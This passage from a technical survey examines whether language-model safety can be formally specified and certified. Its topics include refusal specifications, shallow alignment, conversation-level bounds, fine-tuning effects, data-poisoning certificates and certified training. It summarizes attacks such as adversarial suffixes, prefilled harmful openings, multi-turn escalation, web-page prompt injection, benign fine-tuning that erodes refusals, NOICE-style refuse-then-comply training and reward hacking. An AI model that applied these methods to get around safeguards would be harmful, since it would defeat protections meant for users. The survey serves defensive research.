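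The extra points in the convex hull can make a property fail even when it holds for every prompt. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings 0 and 1, and the model outputs a(1 − a) for an embedding a. The output is 0 for both tokens but 0.25 at the midpoint, so a specification that requires an output below 0.1 holds for every prompt and fails on the hull. A tighter relaxation of the network would not help, because the network itself violates the condition at the midpoint. The verifier would have to split the hull until it had separated the tokens, and with 20 free positions there are far too many combinations to separate.

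How badly can a model behave at such points? Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that if an attacker can choose any embeddings at all, a transformer of the usual design can produce almost any output. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that leads to it. In most current transformers, each layer normalizes its input x, applies attention or a feed-forward network f, and adds the result back to x:

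g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Normalization keeps LN(x) within a fixed distance of zero, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M. In one dimension, this means g reaches every target y. Its output is at most y at x = y − M and at least y at x = y + M, so, because g is continuous, it must equal y somewhere in between. In higher dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem for this step. The argument holds for any continuous f, so training cannot change the conclusion. Stacking surjective layers gives a surjective network.

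For some embeddings, the last layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, spells out a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. Any specification that forbids some output for all possible embeddings is therefore false for such a model, and no sound verifier could certify it.

Jiang and Haghtalab note that the theorem does not carry over directly to prompts. A prompt can contain only the listed embeddings, and a model normally generates its response one token at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the vectors that the last layer produces at all positions together. Counting shows that the conclusion itself fails for short prompts. If the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt leads to one response, so the 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens can produce at most 10⁹⁴ of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the required input lies in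 the hull, because it only bounds the input's distance from the origin, and that bound may reach far beyond the hull.

### Conditions on the output

The most precise condition is a next-token margin. If a is the required token, the specification is

f_a(x) − f_b(x) > 0 for every x in S and every other token b.

Under random sampling, a positive margin does not guarantee that the model outputs a. If every other token's logit is at least m below that of a, the probability of a is at least 1/(1 + 50,256·e⁻ᵐ) for GPT-2's vocabulary. Guaranteeing 99% this way requires a margin of about 15.4. Most other tokens have logits much further below that of a than the closest one does, so a verifier that bounded the whole softmax at once could certify 99% with a smaller margin.

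Refusal at the start of a response is only slightly harder to state. Let R be a list of openings that count as refusals, none of which begins with another, and let δ be the failure rate that the developer accepts. The condition is

π(r₁|x) + π(r₂|x) + … ≥ 1 − δ for every x in S,

with one term for each opening in R. The first token alone is rarely enough, because "I" begins both "I cannot" and "I can help". The verifier has to follow each opening for several tokens and multiply the probabilities along the way.

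A finite automaton can check a whole response for some properties. It is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text one token at a time and ends by accepting or rejecting it. An automaton can detect an email address, a forbidden word or a command that is missing from an approved list. For an automaton A, the condition is

Pr[A accepts y] ≥ 1 − δ for every x in S,

where y is a response sampled from π(·|x). The search tree of Wadhwa and colleagues bounds this probability for one prompt at a time. A developer can also enforce the condition directly, by setting the probability of any token to zero if it would make rejection unavoidable. The condition then holds for every prompt with δ = 0, without any analysis of the network. But the automaton sees only the form of the text. A model that may not write an email address in the usual format can still spell it out in words.

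Logic can capture some kinds of rule following. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treats a prompt as a set of facts and if-then rules. Suppose that the facts are A and D, and the rules are that A implies B, A implies C, D implies E, and C and E together imply F. A model that follows the rules should derive B, C and E in the first step and F in the second. Xue turns this into three conditions: the model must not forget a known fact, it must apply every rule that applies, and it must not add anything that the rules do not support. (Xue calls the last condition soundness, though it concerns the model's reasoning and not a verifier.)

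Each condition corresponds to a kind of attack. In one of Xue's tests, a language model had to list the items that a player could make in a game. A suffix that looked like gibberish made it ignore the rule that wool yields string, so the model left out both string and the fishing rod that requires it. A short program can compute the correct list, so anyone can check such a failure. The approach is harder to apply to safety rules. "If a request is dangerous, refuse it" has the right form, but it doesn't define which requests are dangerous, so someone still has to decide that.

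### Judge models and traits

Developers often leave that decision to a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and gives a verdict. If J(x, y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the condition is

Pr[J(x, y) = 1] ≤ δ for every x in S.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of judge for their statistical intervals. The formula is precise, but J is a large network, so a relaxation would have to bound the language model and the judge together. The certificate would also inherit all the judge's mistakes.

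*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses such a judge to test how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses, and each prompt has a short rubric that explains what compliance means for it. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. Pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

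Turning this procedure into a specification would be awkward. The judge's scores vary from one run to the next, and a response that passes 70% of the time on a single run would still fail about 16% of the time on the median of five. The rubrics are a bigger obstacle. Guo and Wolfe found that the rubrics made grading more accurate, but people had to review each one. A certificate covers a whole set of prompts, and nobody can write or review a rubric for each of 10⁹⁴ prompts.

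Traits such as honesty have no accepted formal condition. A natural candidate is that the model believes every statement p it asserts. Stating this formally requires a function K(x, p) that is true exactly when the model believes p on input x, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of belief for a neural network. The response text alone does not show whether the model believes p. If a model says that a closed shop is open, it may be making an honest mistake based on old information, or it may be lying if it has just read that the shop has closed.

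Researchers can train a probe on the model's activations and use its output in place of K. The condition then becomes precise, but a proof would show only that the model's statements agree with the probe. Non-deception is even harder to specify because a true statement can mislead, so a definition would have to refer to what the listener will conclude and to the model's goals.

Calibration, one part of honesty, has a standard formula. A model is calibrated if 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. But calibration is an average over many claims, so it guarantees nothing about any single response. Checking it also requires knowing which claims are true.

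### How developers describe the behavior they want

Developers have been moving away from rules that a formula could capture. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the company's guidance around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions do not address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value requires a model to be truthful about its own knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Specifying that value raises the problem of defining what a model knows.

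Some of the guidance is deliberately hard to formalize. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A response can therefore be wrong because it sticks to the words of a request or because it departs from them, depending on the situation. Mowshowitz also points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with the hard cases, which a formal condition would have to decide.

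Some behaviors are easier to specify. In one of Guo and Wolfe's prompts, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The rubric counts any response other than a single haiku as a failure. A program could count the lines and, with a pronunciation dictionary, the syllables. The Spec also includes firm red lines, and a clear prohibition is easier to formalize than a balance between values, provided someone can define what it prohibits. So a certificate could cover some of what OpenAI asks for, but for now mostly the parts that matter least for safety.

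### What a certified refusal leaves open

Refusal at the start of a response looks like the best compromise, because it can be specified precisely and is clearly relevant to safety. But the rest of the response may be unprotected.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training at that time mostly affected the first few tokens of a response. The researchers tested 330 harmful instructions on two families of open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. The safety-trained Llama model began 96% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. In ordinary text, such an apology is normally followed by more refusal, so a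 model can appear safe after learning little more than to begin its responses with one.

Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained and base models at each position of a harmful answer. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models went on to produce harmful content over 50% of the time, up from near zero.

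They attribute this to how models are trained. People rarely write training examples in which a response starts to comply and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores responses that the model itself generates, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening that training could penalize.

Later work has partly confirmed this explanation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the effect to a training signal that fades after the early positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that DPO and training on example responses mainly change the early tokens and leave the later ones close to the base model.

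A certificate that the response will open with a refusal would have three gaps. First, it does not help if an attacker can write the opening, as anyone who runs an open-weight model can. Second, a small δ offers limited protection against an attacker who samples many responses, and the safety training may have little effect once a response opens without a refusal. Third, the certificate does not rule out a response that apologizes and then complies.

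Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response, and newer methods change what a verifier would have to certify. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model with DPO in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, the average was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write a short assessment of the request, then a token that determines whether it complies. A certificate could target that token, but it would have to hold for every assessment the model might write first.

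*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes another approach, which may suit verifiers better. If a developer inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response, a linear probe on the model's internal vectors at those tokens can detect whether the text is harmful. Harmful text becomes easier to detect as the response gets longer, and a developer could repeat the check throughout. Linear heads are easy to verify, as the work on guardrail classifiers showed, but a proof about the probe alone would not cover the layers that produce the vectors.

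### From one token to a whole conversation

A guarantee about each token extends to a whole response by addition. Suppose that, for every prompt in S and every partial response that has not yet failed, the next token causes a failure with probability at most δ. Then a response of T tokens fails with probability at most Tδ. With δ = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, this bound is 0.1. The slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ is 0.095 and does not require the tokens to be independent.

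The bound weakens quickly as outputs get longer. An AI agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would need δ = 10⁻⁷ to keep the total at 1%. With δ = 0.0001, the bound would be vacuous.

The sum assumes that the per-token guarantee holds after every partial response that has not failed. This is hard to satisfy because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible partial responses by the thousandth token. A relaxation would have to enclose all those that have not failed, with a hull of token embeddings at each of 999 positions. The bounds on single attention heads were already loose when each token could move by 1%.

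The sum also works only if a particular token completes the failure. In verification, a safety property requires that a bad thing never happens, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that a finite part of a run is enough to show a violation. A ban on email addresses is a safety property because an address is complete at some token. Bad advice may have no such token, because a dangerous instruction can become acceptable when the next sentence warns against following it. A verifier may therefore have to wait for the whole response.

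Conversations add a participant who can react. In each turn, the user can choose the next message after reading the model's last response. The formal condition therefore has to cover every strategy u, meaning every rule for choosing the next message from the conversation so far:

Pr[some response in the conversation is harmful] ≤ δ for every u.

Even without adaptation, the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Wang and colleagues give the example of five-turn conversations drawn from 100 fixed questions, which allow 100⁵, or 10 billion, sequences. In free text, two 20-token messages allow about 10¹⁸⁸.

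Harm can also build up across turns that each look innocent. In case studies, Wang and colleagues found that extra harmless questions made refusals less likely, and that earlier turns supplied context that made the harmful goal clearer to the model. A condition on each message separately would miss this cumulative harm, so the judge has to evaluate the whole conversation.

When a model uses tools, its input can include text from outside. A web page may contain an attacker's instructions, so S has to include any page the agent might open. Tools make part of the output specification easier, because a command to a computer has a fixed format and an automaton can check it against a list. The command's effect is less predictable. Deleting a file may be harmless or disastrous depending on its contents, so a condition on effects needs a model of the computer as well as of the network. *Safety Is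 Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* observes that if an agent's possible paths are few enough to list, a developer can check each one. The remaining risk is that the list does not match the system in use.

### The argument that the property is false

Wang and colleagues make the more basic objection that any language model will produce a catastrophic response somewhere in a large enough space of conversations. If they are right, no sound verifier could certify that such a space contains no catastrophic responses, even with tighter bounds or more computation, because the claim would be false.

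The claim that some prompt can produce a harmful response is offered without proof, and part of it is trivial. Softmax gives every token some probability, so under plain random sampling any response can follow any prompt. A specification can account for this by allowing a small failure rate δ. The more serious claim is that some prompt makes a harmful response likely.

The easiest way to get a model to output harmful text is to include the text in the prompt and ask the model to repeat or translate it. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that an attacker gains little this way, since the attacker must already have the text. But a specification that the model never outputs the text is still false if the model will copy it, and an exception for copying would need its own definition.

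Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument. They describe a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α small but not zero. A prompt s then changes the odds in favor of the bad component, which become

[α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

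Wolf and colleagues assume that text from the bad component remains distinguishable, so each additional sentence of it multiplies the odds of the bad component by e^β on average, for some positive β. The odds then grow exponentially with prompt length. If α is one in a million and β is 1, about 14 sentences make the two components equally likely, and 19 make the bad one 99 times as likely as the other. However small α is, a long enough prompt makes the bad component more likely. They prove a similar result for conversations under a stronger assumption, so limiting the length of each message does not prevent the attack.

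Their experiments on the LLaMA family support parts of this account and give preliminary signs that RLHF makes the bad component easier to distinguish. The assumption about β may still fail for a well-trained chatbot, which can learn to read a user's words without treating them as evidence about how it should behave. If both components gave the user's text the same probability, the prompt would leave the odds unchanged. A limit on the conversation's total length could also stop the odds from growing far enough.

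Some properties hold for every prompt. The domain certificates of Emde and colleagues limit the probability of each listed response whatever the user writes, and blocking certain tokens during sampling ensures that they never appear. In both cases, the guarantee comes from something added to the network. Similarly, Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defense.

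Filters have limits too. Like Pérez-Acle's theorem about programs, the main theorem of *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) rules out exact filters in some cases but allows sound ones that block some permitted outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses standard cryptographic assumptions to construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. A developer could not make a false property of such a model true by restricting S to harmless prompts, because no efficient test could recognize them. The result concerns specially constructed models, and ordinary ones may be easier to filter.

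The argument is therefore strong against a certificate that a network on its own will never produce harmful text for any prompt. It doesn't apply when the prompt can vary only by a small list of substitutions, because the property may well be true there. Suffixes that an attacker can choose freely are an intermediate case. Attacks have found suffixes that defeat many safety-trained models, and those models can't be certified against such suffixes until someone changes them.

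### What would settle the question

An experiment could test how large a set of prompts can be before the property fails. Researchers could take a small preference-tuned model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and collect requests that it refuses. For each request, they could try every one-token suffix, which takes about 50,000 runs, and then every two-token suffix, which takes 2.5 billion. The second step takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a small model. If most requests had a two-token suffix that made the model comply, it would be impossible to certify that model against all suffixes of up to 20 tokens. If none did, and strong attacks with 20 tokens also failed, the property might be true, and a tighter verifier might be able to prove it.

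A second experiment would test the conditions on outputs. Two teams could independently translate clauses of the Model Spec into formal conditions, without using a judge model. Other people would then label new responses, including some written to satisfy a condition while defeating its purpose. If, for the clauses about serious harm, the two teams' conditions nearly always agreed with each other and with the labels, specification would no longer be the main obstacle. If only a judge model came close to the human labels, a certificate for those clauses could be no more reliable than the judge.

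## What fine-tuning changes, and whether it could make a model certifiable

Preference tuning usually keeps a model close to its reference model, so a proof about the reference model might extend to the tuned one. Tuning could also shape the weights so that a verifier can compute tighter bounds. Both ideas work in idealized or small cases, and the four views differ on how much of this would carry over to a chatbot.

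### A bound relative to the reference model

*Learning When to Think* (2026) writes out the ideal solution of KL-regularized tuning with the factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses sampled from the reference model. Suppose that every reward lies between r_min and r_max. The exponential in the numerator is then at most exp(r_max/β), and Z(x), being an average of such exponentials, is at least exp(r_min/β). Therefore

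π*(y|x) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β) · π₀(y|x).

This holds for every prompt, including one an attacker chooses, and for responses of any length. Summing the inequality over any set of responses gives the same limit on their total probability. The domain certificates of Emde and colleagues lack this property because their limit loosens with each token.

The factor depends on β. With a reward range of 2, it is about 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1. If the reference model answers some prompt harmfully once in a million responses, the ideal tuned model does so at most about seven times in a million at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing that the ideal tuned model's rate is below 1% at β = 0.1 would require the reference model's rate to be below about one in 50 billion.

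The same factor limits how much tuning can improve a model, because it also caps how much less likely any response can become. If the reference were Qi and colleagues' base Llama model, which responded harmfully to 69% of harmful instructions, the ideal solution at β = 1, the penalty that makes the upper bound informative here, would still respond harmfully to at least 23% of them, about a third of the original rate. At β = 0.1, that minimum drops to about five in a billion.

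A sharper bound uses the reward of the particular response. The exponential function is convex, so Z(x) is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the reference model's average reward on the prompt. This gives

π*(y|x) ≤ exp((r(x, y) − r̄)/β) · π₀(y|x).

At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 below the average becomes at least 22,000 times less likely, so a small β now helps. But to cover all harmful responses this way, a developer would have to show that the reward model scores every one of them well below average on every prompt, which is a worst-case claim about another large network.

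### Why a trained network can break the bound

Developers never reach the ideal solution, π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, as one approximate optimizer of the objective. For a single prompt, a model π falls short of the best possible value by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). If the average shortfall is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the average divergence from the ideal solution is 0.01, which looks like a good fit.

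Such an average puts almost no limit on the divergence for rare prompts. A prompt that makes up a millionth of the training distribution could have a divergence of 10,000 without raising the average above 0.01. Even on a prompt where the divergence is exactly 0.01, a response with a probability of one in a billion under the ideal solution could have a probability of about 0.08% under the fine-tuned model, which is 800,000 times as high. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that analyses of RLHF often assume that the ratio between the two models' probabilities is bounded. Those analyses therefore assume the property that a certificate would need to prove.

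DPO has the same ideal solution but constrains the model even less. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the training pairs. If tuning halves the probability of the better response and divides that of the worse one by ten, the loss falls, and the probability taken from both goes to responses that don't affect the loss. The loss on a pair also keeps falling as the margin between the two responses' implied rewards grows, so those rewards have no fixed range.

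A developer could enforce a fixed ratio C at run time by using domain certification with the reference model, which also takes the prompt as input, as the guide. With at most T attempts, the probability of any set of responses is at most CT times its probability under the reference model. This requires running both models, and it only prevents tuning from making behavior much worse, so it is useful when the reference model is already safe.

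### Verifying the difference between two networks

A verifier can also use the reference model by bounding how far its outputs can differ from the tuned model's. If the verifier proves that the reference model's logit margin is at least m throughout an input set, and that the two models' margins differ by at most d on that set, then the tuned model's margin is at least m − d there.

Analyzing the original and fine-tuned networks separately gives loose bounds on how much their outputs differ, because it ignores most of what the networks have in common. Suppose the original network outputs ReLU(x) and the tuned version outputs ReLU(1.01x), with x between −1 and 1. Separate bounds place the outputs in the ranges 0 to 1 and 0 to 1.01, so they only show that the difference is between −1 and 1.01. But for any given x, the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.01, and a ReLU cannot increase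 the distance between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01.

*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a verifier that pairs the neurons of two networks and moves through both in step, bounding the differences as it goes. If a layer has weights W in one network and W′ in the other, and receives inputs z and z′, then

W′z′ − Wz = W′(z′ − z) + (W′ − W)z.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. For two identical networks, both terms are zero at every layer, so the proof is immediate. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the convex approximations of the difference and reported speedups of many orders of magnitude on feed-forward ReLU networks. According to *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), ReluDiff could not handle the products in some recurrent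 networks, so a later tool, DiffRNN, used a separate solver for them.

Attention also contains products, but here the approach looks promising. The difference between two attention scores is

q′·k′ − q·k = q′·(k′ − k) + (q′ − q)·k.

Each term multiplies a varying quantity by a difference. The average error of the plane bounds on a product is proportional to the width of each factor's range, so a small difference makes the error small. The second term in the layer formula is harder to control because it depends on the range of z. The verifier has to find that range by ordinary relaxation, and it becomes very loose in a deep transformer.

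Differences in logits also don't always determine which token has the highest logit. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found that tracking differences did not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same label. If the input set crosses a decision boundary, the margin is zero at some input, and any difference can change the label there. The paper proposes a weaker property based on the network's confidence, which may hold over much larger sets.

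Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For an input z, the added product contributes B(Az), so any new difference the layer introduces comes from the eight numbers in Az, which a verifier could track. But low rank doesn't limit the size of the update, and nonlinear layers spread its effects across all the coordinates. Restricting the update to the last few layers would help more, because the difference would be zero in all the earlier ones.

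Even then, the method suits a small update to an already certified model better than it suits safety training. Safety training is supposed to change how a model responds to harmful requests, so the difference between the original and tuned models should be large on those requests.

### What happens to a certificate when the weights change

Many companies fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. A certificate for the original weights does not cover the new ones. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than tuning on harmful data does.

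In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, attacks on models could succeed at high rates while general ability declined only mildly. A developer who tested only for ability could miss the change. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the model still represents harmful requests internally but no longer turns those representations into refusals. LoRA reduced the early damage, but its protection weakened with more fine-tuning.

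The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews work in which harmless examples weakened a model's safety because they resembled harmful ones in the model's representations or gradients. It also describes NOICE, an attack that uses harmless requests to train a model to refuse first and then comply. A certificate that covered only the opening refusal would miss this attack. Researchers have not agreed on why safety training is fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations, including that safety training affects only the first tokens or a sparse set of weights, and that models tend to revert to patterns from initial training.

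A verifier could try to cover future updates in advance by letting every weight vary within an interval, but this gives loose bounds even for one neuron. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and each weight can change by 0.001, its output can change by 4.1 in the worst case, compared with about 0.06 if the changes have random signs. Each multiplication by a fixed weight also becomes a product of two varying quantities, so every layer becomes hard to bound in the way attention already is.

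Guarantees from outside the network have a clear advantage when a model is fine-tuned. The inequality behind domain certification holds whatever the main model's weights are, so fine-tuning that model cannot invalidate it as long as the guide and the filter stay in place. A certificate for a separate guardrail classifier also stays valid. Wadhwa and colleagues' tree search and convex relaxations both have to start again after every update.

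### Bounding the training process

Some researchers apply relaxation to training itself. They ask how much an attacker could change the final model by poisoning the data, meaning by altering or inserting training examples. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute an interval for every weight that contains all the values an attacker could bring about by altering up to n examples in each batch. Their method, abstract gradient training, works as follows:

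1. Start with each weight's interval as a single point, its initial value.
2. For each example in a batch, bound the gradient over all the weights in the current intervals, both with and without the attacker's changes to that example.
3. For each weight, assume that the attacker alters the n examples that could shift its gradient most, and add up the resulting limits.
4. Take a training step with the highest possible gradient to get each interval's new lower end, and with the lowest to get its upper end.
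5. After the last batch, bound the model's output over all the weights in the final intervals.

The intervals can widen even when actual training would correct the damage. For example, a model might output a single number θ, trained to match the average of 100 labels, one of which an attacker can shift by up to 1 in either direction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all the labels in each batch, each step replaces θ with 0.9θ plus a tenth of the average label. The attacker can shift the average by at most 0.01, so they can never shift θ by more than 0.01. The interval method treats θ and its gradient as if they varied independently, so at each step it multiplies the half-width of θ's interval by 1.1 and adds 0.001. After 50 steps the computed half-width is 1.16, more than 100 times the true one.

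Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Their networks were small. One, which predicted household power use, had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. They bounded only the tuning of the last dense layer in a classifier of retinal scans. In a network that steers a car, they bounded only the tuning of the dense layers, which had 100, 50 and 10 neurons. On MNIST, an older defense that trains 3,000 separate models gave stronger guarantees than their method at every attack strength tested, but required far more computation.

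Tighter relaxations help, but their computation time grows quickly. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a classifier with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where the attacker could flip one label. Interval propagation took two seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. A linear program over the whole training run reduced this to 208 in under three minutes, and an exact formulation reached 15 in 54 minutes. They also trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, using vectors from GPT-2 as inputs, but the analysis did not cover GPT-2 itself.

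*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes data changes, training and testing in one exact optimization problem. Its experiments use a single linear layer. On a set of 100 points, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour only for attacks that flip fewer than six labels. The earlier relaxations could not guarantee accuracy above 0% in these experiments.

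Preference tuning of a chatbot is much harder to certify. Interval bounds are especially loose for the loss that classifiers with many classes use, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. DPO does have some convenient structure, because flipping a pair's label changes the gradient for that pair by exactly the gradient of its margin. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), this change does not depend on the model's parameters. That is true when the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from normalization, but not for a deep network. The paper's defense is to remove or down-weight the pairs whose labels matter most.

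Voting among models avoids the relaxation. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split the training data into separate parts, tune a model on each, and let the models vote on every token, so one altered example can affect only one model. Suppose 100 models give 60 votes to token A, 30 to B and 10 to C. An attacker would need to change at least 15 examples to displace A and at least 25 to make C win. For models tuned on preferences, Ghitu and Wicker certified that the first eight tokens of a response would stay the same under a limited attack. Models tuned on example responses were more stable than those tuned with DPO. The main drawback is that many models must run for every token.

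*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a certificate to RLHF. For each response, the method computes how far the reward model's parameters can move before training would switch between encouraging and discouraging that response. Training then gives less weight to responses for which a small move would cause the switch. In tests on a billion-parameter model, this helped most when preference data were scarce.

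All these guarantees concern the influence of the data. A model may still behave badly even if no attacker could have changed its behavior, because models trained on clean preference data can fail on unusual prompts.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

Certified training makes the bound part of what a network learns. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained text classifiers to minimize

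(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ lies between 0 and 1 and IBP supplies the upper bound. Each word could change to any of up to eight similar words. For a typical film review, this allowed about 10³¹ versions. The verifier drew a box around the vectors of the permitted words and passed it through the network, with interval rules for products and softmax where needed.

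The results were much better than IBP's loose bounds would suggest. The table shows the share of film reviews that a convolutional network still classified correctly after a search for damaging substitutions, and the share that IBP could certify.

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

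After certified training, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The gap was nearly as small for a model with attention between two sentences, which got 73.7% correct under attack and 72.4% certified. Every case used the same relaxation method, so the tightness of the bounds depends heavily on the weights.

Training can close the gap between a network's true output range and the range IBP gives. Suppose a network computes 10x in one neuron and 9x in another, then subtracts. Its output is x, but for x between −1 and 1, IBP gives a range from −19 to 19. A network that computes x directly has the same output and no gap. The ordinary training loss is the same for both networks, but certified training penalizes the first one heavily.

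This preference is a drawback when a task is easier to learn with large terms that cancel. Jia and colleagues' classifier reached 81% accuracy on unaltered reviews, compared with 89% after ordinary training. It reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual.

Certified training reduces accuracy more in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, leading IBP-based methods in 2024 classified about 53% of images correctly and certified about 35% for pixel changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary networks classify about 95% of unaltered images correctly. Developers can choose a different balance between accuracy and certification, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) treats the choice of training settings as a problem with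 several objectives.

Certificates can also fail on texts longer than those used in training. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* studied this problem in small text classifiers that carry a running state from token to token. Training on finite texts could not control the parts of the state that change over spans longer than those texts. Training on a bound that covers any number of repetitions of an altered passage preserved nearly all the certificates for one simple design, with accuracy above 80% in each of three training runs. For Mamba, a more widely used design, accuracy fell below 78% in two of the three runs.

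### Transformers with a limit on their sensitivity

A Lipschitz bound limits a network's sensitivity everywhere at once. A network f has Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

With a small K, a positive margin at one input would certify a ball around it without further analysis. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers to predict text under such a limit. Standard transformers are poorly suited to this because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, and adding a layer's result to its input can double the bound at each layer. Newhouse and colleagues therefore divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, replaced the addition with a weighted average, and removed layer normalization. Throughout training, they also limited how far each weight matrix could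 stretch a vector.

The largest models had 145 million weights and trained on internet text.

| Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary training) | 39.4% |

The model with the highest bound also trained on four times as much text as the ordinary one. Its bound is useless for certification, since even a logit margin of 100 would certify a prediction only against embedding changes smaller than 10⁻²⁶². The bound of 10 is also weak. Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root mean square, which averages over all the logits, so the average change can be small even when two logits change a lot. With about 50,000 tokens and a bound of 10, the margin between two tokens can change by up to 3,170 times the change in the embeddings. A margin of 5 would therefore certify a prediction only against changes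 of at most about 0.16% of an embedding's maximum size.

The enormous bound may greatly overstate the accurate model's sensitivity, because Newhouse and colleagues obtained it by combining worst cases layer by layer. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, so the network was operating far from its worst case. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, limiting the weights reduced the bound from 7,619 to 15 without reducing accuracy, which was only 45%. A method that analyzed the whole network around a particular prompt might give far better bounds for the text model too.

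### Certified preference tuning

No one appears to have trained a generative language model to minimize a certified bound on its worst-case responses. The Lipschitz transformers come closest, but they limit sensitivity in general rather than any specified behavior. Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds even for machine translation.

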